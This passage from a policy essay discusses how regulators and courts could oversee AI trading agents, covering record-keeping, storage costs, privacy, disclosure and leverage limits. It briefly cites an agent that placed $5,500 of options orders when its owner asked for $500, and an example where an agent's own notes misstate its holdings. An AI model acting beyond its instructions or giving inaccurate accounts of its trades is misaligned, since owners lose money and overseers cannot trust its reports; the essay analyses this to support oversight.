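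Regulators need to see patterns across accounts, such as thousands of agents buying shares in one small company within a minute, or complaints that all involve the same model update. They also have to check the data firms send them. *Risky business* (2026) reports that when Australia's regulator, ASIC, reviewed 52 CFD sellers, it found over 70 million erroneous transaction reports, and that most sellers did little or nothing to monitor how their clients' trading turned out. The reports should cover every private customer, however the broker classifies them, because the UK's FCA has warned that some firms persuade retail clients to become "professional" ones, who have fewer protections.

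A court or arbitrator has to reconstruct one decision. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, list ten kinds of record that this can require, and found no study of trading agents that kept all of them. For the owner who asked for $500 of options and got $5,500, the important ones would be:

- the owner's exact words, with the time of each change to the instructions and settings
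- the broker's own instructions to the model, and any notes the agent had saved
- the prices and articles the agent received, with the time each arrived
- the model's version and settings
- each order, which instruction it was meant to carry out, and whether the owner approved it
- the broker's record of what it actually bought

The agent's own explanation should be kept on file too, but Ren and colleagues rank it as the weakest evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the trade. In their hypothetical example, the agent's notes show 3,000 shares of Nvidia, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The model's version matters because developers update models that customers use over the internet, and the version running on the day of the trade may no longer be available.

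With an outside agent, no single firm has all these records. The broker has the requests that reach it, and the AI service has the owner's instructions. A shared reference number on each request would let an arbitrator match the two sets, if both firms had to keep their records. Even complete logs may not settle who was at fault. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

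### Objections to requiring these reports

*Cost* is a weak objection for large brokers. If Robinhood stored 100 kilobytes for each of its 30 million daily tool calls, a year's records would come to about 1,100 terabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $260,000 a year, or less than $2 per agentic account. Staff to prepare and check the reports would cost more than storage. As a rough guide, the 63 sellers subject to Australia's CFD limits spent A$6.2 million in total on setting up, or about A$98,000 each, which ASIC found was considerably less than expected. A small broker with 500 agentic accounts could still find that too expensive, so it might send raw data to the regulator and let the regulator do the calculations.

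Privacy is a more serious concern, because people tell an agent things that never appear in an order, such as the loss of a job. Published tables can leave out any group with fewer than, say, 100 accounts. The logs should stay with the firms unless the account owner or a court asks for them. Approved researchers can work with the data on a secure system without taking copies.

Returns, turnover and charges reveal very little about how an agent works, although firms will also argue that the reports reveal trade secrets. The broker's hidden instructions are more sensitive. Regulators need to see them, though competitors don't, because even a minor detail such as a list of top movers in the prompt can change what thousands of agents buy.

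Publishing returns by model could easily do harm. If customers saw that one model earned 14% last year and another 9%, many would move their money to the first, even if the gap was luck. In the production study, agents with identical prompt templates ended up about $3,500 apart. A regulator could require at least a year of results, show a range for each model and forbid advertisements that rank them, but some people will still switch to whichever model earned the most. It would be reasonable to give returns by model only to regulators and researchers at first, while publishing each model's charges and turnover, which depend less on luck.

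#### Whether anyone acts on a warning

India's experience suggests that many customers will ignore the figures, as does the persuasion experiment in which disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Rachana Baid, dean of NISM, an Indian training institute that SEBI set up, argues in the institute's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026) that the figure of nine in ten traders losing is "a statistic about strangers", because everyone assumes it describes someone else. Baid would show traders, at every login, their own results since they opened the account.

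One of Baid's own figures casts doubt on this remedy. Among Indian traders who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years, 88% kept trading, the same share as among those who had gained that much. People with losses that large presumably knew about them, and more than 95% of those who continued lost again. A personal statement may help the owner of an agentic account more, because the owner might not know that the agent has trailed an index fund, but that is a guess. Baid recommends testing such measures in randomised trials before making them compulsory, and statements for agentic accounts should be tested the same way.

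Disclosure can still help customers who never read it. Journalists can use it to compare brokers, which gives a broker with the worst figures a reason to improve its default settings. Regulators can use it to find problems that customers wouldn't recognise. The Australian review led 28 firms to refund more than A$36 million for using a prohibited method to calculate how much money clients had to put up.

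The strongest alternative is to impose limits or defaults instead of warnings. Australia's order restricted leverage, inducements and how much clients could lose, and did not require a loss-percentage warning. The evidence for it is stronger than for any warning discussed here. Retail clients' total net losses fell from an average of A$371 million a quarter to A$33 million, though they also had far fewer accounts and much smaller positions.

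Limits have weaknesses too. Euromoney's *Europe’s retail FX CFD ban ‘ineffective’ before being scrapped* argues that there was little evidence that the EU's leverage limits did anything except push business offshore. In India, average daily turnover in index options fell by 17% after the November 2024 restrictions, but in the six months to March 2026 it was 24% above its earlier level. These figures include trading by institutions as well as individuals.

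For agentic accounts, hard limits on leverage and order size should probably come before a warning screen, because they work while the owner is asleep. But a regulator can't set them sensibly without outcome data. The Australian regulator had years of evidence on CFD losses when it chose its leverage limits, and it could judge the results because it collected data from 63 sellers before and after the limits took effect. Nobody has comparable data for setting a daily order limit for agents. Brokers could start reporting outcomes to regulators now, with cautious default limits that they vary at random to learn what the limits should be.
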